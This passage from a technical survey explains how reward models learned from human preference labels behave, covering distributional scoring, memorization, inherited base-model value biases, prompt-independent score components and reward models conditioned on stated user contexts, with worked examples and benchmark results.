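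### Scores that come with a spread

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, trains a reward model to predict a range of utilities for each reply. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that labelers choose A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Here Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given value. Another version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility levels. Zhang's similar model also learned from ties and the strength of each preference. Training here uses only which reply won, so the model can learn a wide spread only from results against many opponents, such as when a reply sometimes beats very good replies and sometimes loses to poor ones.

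To estimate how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the average utilities / (variance of the average utilities + average variance within replies)

A value near 1 means that the text of the replies accounts for nearly all the variation in utility, and a lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of it.

| Training labels | r², average and spread | r², ten levels |
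|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The merger is detectable in both versions, since r² is lowest for the combined data in each column. But r² is 0.53 both for a set of labels that mixes two standards and for a set given under a single standard. Developers can therefore use r² to compare datasets with the same kind of model, but a single value doesn't show whether a dataset mixes standards.

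Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range instead of its average, the ten-level model scored the unsafe reply higher on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1%. Its agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An unsafe reply that is good by one standard and terrible by the other has a wide range, so using the bottom of that range lowers its score.

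Like Zhang's model, distributional preference learning can't identify the missing context. Caution can also be the wrong response to a wide spread. If children love the flashlight reply and students dislike it, a cautious score lowers the reply's rating everywhere, including in an app for six-year-olds. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the replies with wide spreads to find the cause.

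### Whether such a score describes anything

Premise 4 of the argument against descriptive meaning is that training keeps no record of which question each labeler settled on. This is mostly true of standard training data. The exception is context that the model can infer from the prompt, as it did with Anthropic's original labels. The model can't infer the labeler's context from a prompt like "Why is the sky blue?"

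Even without that record, the order of the scores has a definite meaning under the assumptions of the Borda theorem. It shows which replies win more often, on average, against a certain pool of replies when labelers have a certain mix of contexts in mind. This is a claim about votes that new labels could refute, and it is incomplete unless the pool and the mix are specified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes a similar view, calling the learned reward "partially identified, aggregation-dependent".

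Developers can easily report the pool of replies, because they usually generate the replies themselves. The mix of contexts is much harder to report, because it depends on what labelers imagined, and nobody asked them.

Even this description is only approximate for real reward models. According to Sun and colleagues, estimating a separate score for each of N replies requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or several thousand for 1,000 replies. Developers often have only about 500 comparisons for that many replies, because most replies appear in just one. The reward model therefore has to generalize from similar text, so the third assumption of the theorem fails as well.

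Some reward models score a reply by adding up fixed features, each multiplied by a learned weight. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such a model can score one reply below another even though every labeler prefers it, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons rank this pair wrongly. Later work extends the result to some richer models. With unrestricted scores, a reply that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count, so this can't happen.

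## What trained reward models respond to

The most modest of the three readings is that a reward model's scores forecast labelers' choices. Those forecasts could be good even though the model has to generalize from similar text. Developers test them by training the model on some of the labels and counting how often, in the rest, the reply the labeler chose gets the higher score.

*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard reward model trained on Anthropic's data correctly predicted 72.0% of held-out preference labels. That may be close to the best possible result. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. If they agree with each other at the same rate, even a model that knew how crowdworkers would split on every pair could predict at most about 75% of labels. It would reach 75% if every pair split 75 to 25, and less if some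 splits were closer and others more lopsided with the same overall agreement.

On four sets of comparisons from other sources, the standard reward model was right only 58.8% of the time on average. Part of the drop may come from labelers applying different standards, and part probably comes from the features that the scores depend on. Several groups have tried to identify these features.

### What reward models memorize

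In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much a reward model's result on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They used two datasets in which participants wrote prompts and judged the replies. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs, with replies from 21 models, and Community Alignment supplied about 137,000, with replies from one model.

For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different random subsets. They kept each participant's pairs together, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other 5. They then calculated

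memorization = average predicted chance of the labeler's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was held out

Suppose a participant chose a one-line reply over a long one. If the 20 models trained on this pair give that choice a 95% chance on average and the other 5 give it 40%, memorization is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, which means the models favor the participant's choice only after training on it.

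The models were right on 63% of held-out pairs for PRISM and 69% for Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues had trained them for longer than usual to bring out memorization. After a single pass through the data, the figures were 65% and 72%.

To find out what the results depended on, the researchers annotated each reply with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' information about participants and models. They then trained a small network to predict the reward models' results from these features, and used a standard method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The table shows the average size of these contributions for PRISM.

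| Feature group | Pairs in training | Held-out pairs | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each reply | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| How strongly the participant preferred the chosen reply | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The identity of the model that wrote a reply affected the scores most, although the reward models never received its name and could only pick up its style. The reward models ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the participants did. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was between 0.81 and 0.85. A score based on the style of popular models is therefore often a decent forecast of which reply participants will prefer, but it fails when a less popular model writes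 the better reply. The reward models got those pairs of replies right mainly by memorizing them.

Held-out pairs were easier for the reward models to predict when the participant had chosen the longer or more complex reply, or the one that did what the user asked. The models had to memorize the pairs where the participant had chosen a refusal or a very short reply, sometimes only a word long. If a physics student prefers a two-sentence answer about scattering to a page about flashlights, such a model will probably rank the two answers wrongly.

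A wide score gap on a new pair is weak evidence that anyone strongly prefers the higher-scoring reply. As the last row of the table shows, when participants strongly preferred one reply, the reward models learned to predict that choice confidently for pairs in the training data, but mostly failed to do so for held-out pairs. For PRISM, this result partly follows from the training loss, which used the strength of each preference. The same pattern appeared for Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength.

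Community Alignment contained no differences between models for reward models to learn, but reward models trained on it picked up another accident of how the data was collected. They did much worse on held-out pairs from participants with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in those participants' English or choice of topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

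These results come from reward models built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that leading developers use. A reduced version of the PRISM experiment, using a model with 3 billion parameters, gave strongly correlated results and nearly the same order of importance, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. The estimates are also noisy because there are only five held-out results per pair. The analysis is correlational, so some of the apparent effect of length could be due to thoroughness.

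### Scores for one-word replies

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every reply is possible for single tokens but not for whole paragraphs. Each model has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

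Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to very different words. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to broken pieces of code.

The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those of people on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices covering some 7,500 items. Kendall's tau between a reward model's ranking and the visitors' ranking averaged 0.29, so the two ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between pairs of reward models, it averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five of the models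 and "Sports bra" for one.

One troubling difference is that visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while its average rank among the reward models was about 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give terms for identity groups low scores because these terms often appear in unsafe or rejected replies in the training data. If so, a model could score a group's name low even if no labeler judged the group negatively.

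The comparison with EloEverything is only an indirect test of the forecasting claim, because its visitors saw pictures, answered a differently worded question, and did not provide the labels that trained the models. The models could correlate poorly with these visitors' answers and still accurately forecast those of the original labelers. The disagreement between reward models is more relevant because developers often treat such models as interchangeable, though differences in training data could explain some of the disagreement.

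### Value leanings from the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced part of that disagreement to the language models that developers build reward models on. They gave ten leading open reward models 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

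On prompts asking for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts asking for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

These ten models also differed in size and training, so the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama-based ones after that many comparisons.

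Two published reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves more of a base model's abilities, which might also preserve its biases.

The leanings exist before any training on preferences. Christian and colleagues used the ratio of two language models' probabilities as a reward score, as in DPO. They compared Llama with Gemma as if someone had produced Llama by training Gemma on a reward model, and gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. The implied score for "Freedom" was higher than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, with models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

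The base model's influence is a serious problem for anyone who treats a reward score as a report about labelers. Two developers could buy the same labels and follow the same procedure, but start from different base models and end up with reward models that differ in how they score love and freedom. The labelers can't explain the difference, since the labels are the same. Probably few of their comparisons had any bearing on love or freedom, so the base model largely determined those scores.

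These findings may not fully extend to ordinary replies, because the replies tested were single words and the controlled training runs used base models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. When the choice is between two explanations of the sky, for example, the labels may contain much more relevant information, and the base model's tendencies may matter less.

### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

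A reward model receives both the prompt and the reply, but training doesn't force it to use both. Each pair of replies usually comes with just one prompt, so when wording alone distinguishes the chosen reply from the rejected one, the model can reduce the loss just as well without using the prompt.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a public reward model by replacing prompts with others from the model's training data. The score gaps between replies stayed centered around their original values. For example, if the flashlight reply had scored 1.39 higher than the scientific one, it would typically have scored higher by a similar amount with an unrelated prompt.

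Mao and colleagues therefore split a score into two parts:

score = prompt-related part (depends on prompt and reply) + prompt-free part (depends on the reply only)

For two replies, they define the prompt-free gap d by considering the prompts that could plausibly have led to both. It is the number for which

average over those prompts of sigmoid(score gap − d) = ½

Once d is subtracted, neither reply is ahead until the prompt is specified. Suppose only two equally likely prompts are plausible. Both ask why the sky is blue, but one adds "Explain like I'm five" and the other adds "Be scientific". The table gives the flashlight reply's lead in two hypothetical reward models.

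| Reward model | Lead with "Explain like I'm five" | Lead with "Be scientific" | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the prompt | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 and −2 |
| Mostly ignores it | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

The second model gives the flashlight reply a higher score even when the user asks for science. Nobody would notice this if the training data contained only the first prompt.

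The part of a reward score that doesn't depend on the prompt can be useful, since a garbled reply is worse than a readable one after almost any prompt. It becomes a problem when it outweighs the part that depends on what the user asked for. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not be a simple sum of the two parts in every reward model, so their figures are approximations.

Pairwise labels don't determine the general level of a reward model's scores for a prompt, but in practice that level contains useful information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to select the top 30% of 1,512 replies to 378 prompts. The selected replies had an average helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

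The researchers then subtracted each prompt's typical score, which leaves the order of replies to the same prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models. For the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points.

Raw scores are therefore more comparable across prompts in practice than the mathematics suggests, though pairwise training doesn't guarantee that such comparisons will work. The result also doesn't show that the models make good use of the prompt, because even a score based on the reply alone would be lower on average for prompts that tend to get poor replies.

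### How much the conversation counts

Many prompts include a long conversation, and details early in it can determine which reply is better. For example, if a user mentions at the start that the question comes from a six-year-old, labelers don't have to guess the asker's age.

Dou and colleagues tested how much their reward model used such details by deleting the conversation from the beginning and checking the model's accuracy on what was left.

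| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

They conclude that the model relies mainly on the reply. The test supports this less strongly than it appears to, because they deleted the end of the conversation last, and they also found that the relevant information tends to be there. A person who saw only the final question might judge many of these pairs almost as well as someone who saw the whole conversation.

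The measurements of attention, the weights that a network gives to different parts of its input, are also ambiguous. Most of the attention went to markers at the start and end of the text. The conversation received only 5% to 22%, depending on the layer, but the reply received a similar share, 6% to 20%.

Dou and colleagues provide more convincing evidence: when they edited a conversation so that a good reply no longer suited it, the reply's score stayed high. These were hand-picked examples from a single reward model with 8 billion parameters, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

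### Two separate failures

A reward score can be a poor guide to which reply suits a user for two reasons. First, the labelers may not have been told who the reply was for or how it would be used. If they see only "Why is the sky blue?", no training method can extract from their choices which reply suits a child and which suits a physicist. Second, the labels may be clear, but the reward model learns something else from them, such as a preference for longer replies. Collecting labels for a specific use would fix only the first problem.

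An experiment by Mao and colleagues isolates the second. They took half of a public preference dataset and added a copy of each example with the label reversed. The copy's prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible" if labelers had chosen the longer reply, or for the longest possible response if they had chosen the shorter one. Each copy's prompt thus stated the standard for its label.

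A model that used the prompts could have learned from both versions without conflict, but a small reward model with standard training came to favor the replies that the original labelers had rejected, largely regardless of the prompt. It scored 46.4% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original examples alone.

Mao and colleagues then changed the training procedure to concentrate on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and postpone the others. The result rose to 51.6% with the same mixed labels, so the labels already contained the information.

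Ordinary preference data show a similar effect. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the formatting, wordiness and tone of chosen replies while trying to preserve their content. In reward models with standard training, these edits often changed the score gap between chosen and rejected replies considerably, and sometimes reversed it. *DynaCF* therefore gives less weight during training to pairs on which the model is currently sensitive to such edits.

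This change raised accuracy on a set of hard comparisons, in which superficial features are misleading, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance. The labels were the same before and after, so at least that part of the problem came from how the models learned.

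Other results fit the second failure. Reward models trained on every individual label still gave contested pairs wide score gaps, although the labels recorded the disagreement. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that describe the style the user wants. The best model picked the right reply out of four only 49% of the time. Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies.

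Developers can tell the two failures apart by adding a sentence that names the reader and repeating the comparison with both the labelers and the reward model. If the labelers had been split and now agree, the original labels didn't settle which response was better. If the labelers change their choice but the order of the scores stays the same, the reward model isn't using the added information. Both failures can occur in the same pair, in which case paying for use-specific labels may bring little improvement until the training also changes.

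## Reward models that are told the context

A developer who wants a reward model to distinguish a child's question from a physicist's can add information about the reader to the model's input. Pitis and colleagues propose first determining the context, such as a five-year-old asking why the sky is blue, and then having the reward model score the replies for that context only.

Giving a reward model the context requires little change to the model. Developers put a sentence such as "The user is five years old" before the conversation, and the model outputs a single number as usual. Determining the context is harder. The developer of a reading app can write one sentence that covers every user, and some users state their purpose in the chat. Otherwise, a language model has to infer the context from the prompt or from the user's earlier choices.

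Separating the steps also lets developers decide how to combine contexts that conflict. Standard training in effect combines them by Borda count, whether or not developers intend it. With a separate score for each context, developers can average the scores using weights they choose, let a selected panel decide (jury learning), or deliberately use the Borda count. They then have to write down the weights, which lets other people dispute them.

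### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong such a system can be. For each context, let p be the share of users who have it and g the true score gap between two replies. The reward model has its own estimates, a share q and a gap h. The true overall gap and the model's version of it are

true gap = sum over contexts of p × g

model's gap = sum over contexts of q × h

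Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting the sum of p × h, gives

true gap − model's gap = sum of p × (g − h) + sum of h × (p − q)

The size of a sum is never more than the combined sizes of its terms, so

total error ≤ sum of p × |g − h| + sum of |h| × |p − q|

The first sum is the error within contexts, which remains even when the context is known. The second is the error about which context applies. Confusing two contexts adds more to this error when the model's scores in them differ widely.

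Suppose 70% of the people who ask about the sky are children and 30% are physics students. Each gap below is the flashlight reply's score minus the scientific reply's.

| | Child | Physics student | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of users | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| True gap | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Model's assumed share | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model's gap | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The model's overall gap is off by 1. The error within contexts is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the error about contexts is 1.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the bound is 1.3. The actual error is smaller because the model's mistakes about the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel.

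This model ranks the replies correctly for children and for students, but incorrectly overall. With the right mix of users, its gap would have been 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.3, which has the correct sign. Even with perfect gaps, the wrong mix would have given 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The flashlight reply should score higher overall only if more than 60% of users are children, so a moderate mistake about the mix can reverse the order.

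The bound is simpler when one specific person is asking. The error is then at most the model's error in the true context plus the difference between the model's gaps in the true and assumed contexts. If a child asks and the system assumes a student, the model's gap is −2.5 when it should be +2. Of that 4.5 error, 0.5 is the model's error in the child's context and 4 comes from assuming the wrong context.

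Stating contexts may only move error from one sum to the other, without reducing the total. If a system doesn't distinguish contexts at all, the second sum is zero and the first contains all the error. At the other extreme, the context could be "the flashlight reply is preferred". Scoring is then trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the best reply.

Pitis and colleagues conjecture a gradual trade-off between these extremes. They hope a short description such as "the reader is a child" will settle many comparisons at once. If so, labelers might be more useful describing contexts than comparing replies to vague prompts.

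### A dataset of reversals

The proposal depends on reward models using a stated context correctly, but most preference data can't be used to test this. Each pair of replies in the Preference Bench dataset comes with a criterion, but one reply is usually better regardless of it. UltraRM, an ordinary reward model with 13 billion parameters, picked the preferred reply 88.8% of the time without the criterion and 91.0% with it.

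Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which every preference reverses in another context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. A criterion about nutrition and history favors the first reply, while one about economic impact favors the second. Another version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a short scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition. A model that ignores the context can't tell which judgment applies, so it should be right about 50% of the time.

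| | No context | Given the criterion | Given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, a smaller ordinary reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Human checkers | – | 97% | 95% |

Ordinary reward models thus use a plainly stated criterion well. Scenarios are harder, because the model has to infer, for example, what a student in a nutrition class would want from an essay. Fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples, some of them general comparisons with a bland context such as "Overall quality", nearly closed that gap.

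GPT-4 Turbo wrote the replies, criteria and scenarios, and also filtered out unclear cases. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the right choice fairly easy to see once the context is known. The researchers themselves served as the human checkers, judging 100 pairs from each version without seeing the answers. The fine-tuned model had also trained on other examples from the same process, so 98.5% probably overstates how well it handles new contexts. On a separate dataset, in which general instructions to the assistant determine the better reply, fine-tuning still raised its score substantially, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

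The same researchers also tried contexts that conflict with ordinary standards of quality. They told the models that replies to Chatbot Arena prompts should be nonsense and that the ratings should be random. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original voters about half the time. UltraRM agreed with them 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction.

Asking for random ratings is an odd test of a program that always gives the same text the same score. A second instruction, to rate poor replies higher, is a cleaner test, because a model that follows it should agree with the voters well below 50% of the time. UltraRM again agreed with them 72% of the time. Agreement fell to 52% for the fine-tuned model and 39% for GPT-4 Turbo.

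UltraRM scored 87.6% on the reversals, so it does not ignore added text in general. It seems to use a criterion to choose between two good replies, but not to prefer a reply it would normally score as bad over a good one. Real uses sometimes require that preference. For example, a teacher collecting flawed explanations for a class exercise needs the reply with the physics mistake to score higher.

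### Written principles as input

Several groups have since trained reward models that take a written principle as input, along with the prompt and the reply. The table compares three of these models with others that were not given principles at some stage.

| Reward model | Test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything (June 2025) | RABench | 81.9% | 67.4% when trained and tested without principles |
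| Nvidia's Flexible Principles model (September 2025) | PrincipleBench | 91.6% | 89.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT (October 2025) | Omni-RewardBench, text only, ties allowed | 75.3% | 54.9% when trained without criteria |

RewardAnything is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads a principle, a prompt and several replies, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the replies. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles for *RewardAnything*, such as favoring concise language without jargon. They trained the model on 150 of these and used the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4% on RABench, and GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four language models whose combined rankings served as the correct answers, which may have raised its score.

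A version of RewardAnything without principles still got 67.4% of the pairs right, so many of the pairs must have a reply that is better under most principles. This is unsurprising because ten language models of different strengths wrote the replies, all with instructions to follow the principle. A stronger model would tend to follow it more closely and also write better in other ways.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a principle can counteract a known bias. They used an existing benchmark whose hard cases pair a short correct reply with a longer, better-formatted wrong one, and told the models to put accuracy above style. RewardAnything was right in 84.4% of the hard cases, while six ordinary reward models ranged from 35.3% to 56.1%. But the language model that RewardAnything started from already scored 74.4%, so most of its advantage doesn't come from the special training.

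Nvidia's model gives its score a more definite interpretation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained it to answer yes or no to whether a reply satisfies a principle such as "clarity". The score is

score = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

A score of 2.2 means that "yes" is nine times as likely as "no" in the model's output, whatever the prompt, while a Bradley-Terry score of 2.2 has no such fixed meaning. Developers would still have to check whether about nine in ten replies with a yes-or-no score of 2.2 are clear.

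The training data came from written feedback in which people explained what was good or bad about a reply. A language model extracted about 1.2 million principles from it, each with a yes-or-no verdict. Wang and colleagues kept roughly 33,000, mainly by requiring that similar principles appear in the feedback of every person who had judged the reply. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes standards that only one kind of reader would apply.

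PrincipleBench contains 487 comparisons in which three people agreed that one reply satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. An ordinary reward model that never saw the principles got 89.5% of the comparisons right, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a model uses a principle. A set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and coding comparisons gives better evidence that the scores depend on which principle the model receives. On that set, the model's result fell from 76.3% to 70.9% when the researchers gave it the same principle, accuracy of information, for every item.

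Omni-RewardBench, from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also tests reward models, including general-purpose models acting as judges. It contains 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, audio clips and 3D objects, with criteria that people wrote. The best existing model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 66.5% of the time when "tie" was a possible answer and 76.7% when it wasn't. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

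The drop from 75.3% to 54.9% in the table is the clearest sign of what ordinary preference data leave out. Jin and colleagues trained one model on 248,000 general comparisons plus 69,000 that came with a stated preference, and another on the general comparisons alone. Both models received the criteria during the test. The general comparisons evidently did little to teach the second model to judge text by a stated criterion, even though there were more than three times as many.

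### Contexts inferred from past choices

Users rarely write down a criterion, so developers may want to infer one. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo guess a criterion for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the prompt and the two replies. With these criteria, the fine-tuned model's agreement with the voters rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 Turbo could also see which reply had won, agreement rose to 90.9%. That figure shows how much a good description of the context might add, but it is inflated because a criterion written with knowledge of the result can simply describe the winning reply.

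A fairer approach is to predict a person's later choices from their earlier ones. In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo simulated five invented users, choosing between replies according to each user's written profile. It then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of these choices, and the fine-tuned reward model used the reconstruction to predict that user's other choices.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
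|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The actual profile | 80.3% |

For one of the users, accuracy without a profile was 31.3%, far below chance, because the model's default assumptions were nearly the opposite of that user's preferences. A profile inferred from 32 choices raised accuracy to 76.4%. Real people are less consistent than a language model simulating a user, so inferring a real person's profile would probably take more choices.

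Developers can skip the written profile and put a user's past choices directly into the reward model's input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Using Context Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested whether reward models trained on such input use it properly. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past choices, so that someone who always took the simpler explanation now appeared to take the harder one. Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, 85.95% stayed the same.

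Some predictions should stay the same, because a user's taste for simple explanations doesn't affect whether 17 times 24 is 408. But the datasets in this study were meant to contain personal differences, and the models did depend on the past choices in another way. On one dataset, including those choices raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of which replies the user had preferred.

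Their remedy changes a small set of the reward model's weights for each user. For every past choice, it adds

change in weights = η × v × (k(chosen) − k(rejected))

Here k is the network's internal summary of a reply, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the step size. New replies that resemble the chosen ones then tend to score higher. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the model can no longer treat the two cases alike. This method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best competing methods.

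### Assistants that have to recognize the context

Two other benchmarks test assistants rather than reward models, but they are relevant to the second source of error. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories of chats between simulated users and an assistant. In one, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, because of an earlier disagreement, and on computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The user reveals these preferences through feedback over several chats. The assistant then gets a new request and has to state which preference applies.

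None of the ten models did this well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. About half of what it stated was correct (49% precision), and it found about two thirds of what the user wanted (65% recall). With only the relevant past chats, it reached 70% precision and 85% recall. In a separate test of written replies, it averaged 7.2 out of 10 for satisfying the user's preference with the full history and 9.6 when the preference was stated outright.

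The model's main difficulty was therefore recognizing which preference applied, since it had little trouble satisfying a preference it knew. In terms of the bound, the error about contexts was larger than the error within them. These models are more than a year old, and language models both simulated the users and graded the replies, so the size of the improvement matters more than the exact figures.

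*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer assistants that knew a user's preference and had to decide whether it should guide the answer. Each of the 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee from a single origin asks what to order at a market. The user has enough credit for any drink in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

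The assistants first chose among four prepared replies, then wrote their own answers. The table shows how often they handled both situations correctly, and how often their written answers followed the preference in both.

| Assistant | Chose correctly in both | Wrote suitable answers in both | Followed the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
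| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right prepared reply both times. When it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. A stricter instruction about when to apply preferences raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answer pairs that were suitable from 17.9% to 26.8%.

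Another language model scored the written answers strictly, counting even implicit use of the preference as a failure when the assistant should have set it aside. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation. They caution against comparing the two success rates directly, so the drop in success from choosing answers to writing them is hard to measure. Still, the assistants followed the preference in both situations in at least 71% of the scored pairs, which is too often for strict grading alone to explain.

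Choosing among finished replies is closer to what a reward model does. A reward model that is told the situation might therefore catch mistakes that an assistant makes when writing. But if it were right in both situations only two thirds of the time, like the best assistant here, it would still often score the wrong reply higher.

### Whether a stated context is ever complete

A critic could object that the same problem recurs within any stated context. "The user is five" leaves open whether the child wants a quick answer at bedtime or help with a school project, and whether English is the child's first language. Pitis and colleagues concede that a prompt may never fully specify what a user wants. The true gap of +2 for children in the worked example might be an average of +3 for 80% of them and −2 for the other 20%. Developers could divide those groups further, with no obvious place to stop.

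Developers can measure how much ambiguity remains by giving several labelers the same context and seeing how often they still disagree. Jin and colleagues did this when building their benchmark, with three people judging each pair by a written criterion. They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the labels conflicted. Some of those conflicts were probably mistakes or differences in taste, so 15% is only a rough measure of how often the criterion didn't settle the choice. Because the conflicting items were removed, scores on the finished benchmark apply only to cases that the criterion settled.

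Other projects report higher agreement. In PairPref, two people who checked 200 pairs agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied, although they checked a revised sample rather than the exact collection given to the assistants. In RABench, agreement on whether a ranking reflected its principle was 89%. These figures are not fairly comparable with the 65% sometimes found without context, because the developers had designed or filtered the items to be clear.

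High agreement among labelers can also hide ambiguity in the context. If every labeler pictures a child who speaks fluent English, they will all choose the same reply, and nobody will notice that the context didn't mention fluency. Developers can look for such assumptions by adding a fact to the context and asking again. If the ranking reverses when the context says the child is just learning English, the original description left out a fact that the comparison depends on.

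Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, offer a way to check whether a particular pair is really about its stated criterion. One AI judge scores both replies on the criterion, and another scores their overall quality without seeing it. The attribution ratio compares the two gaps:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap

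Suppose the criterion is "a five-year-old can follow this". If the flashlight reply leads by 6 points on the criterion and by 2 points overall, the ratio is 1. If it leads by 2 on the criterion and by 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that something other than simplicity explains most of its advantage. The method discards pairs with a ratio below 0.6.

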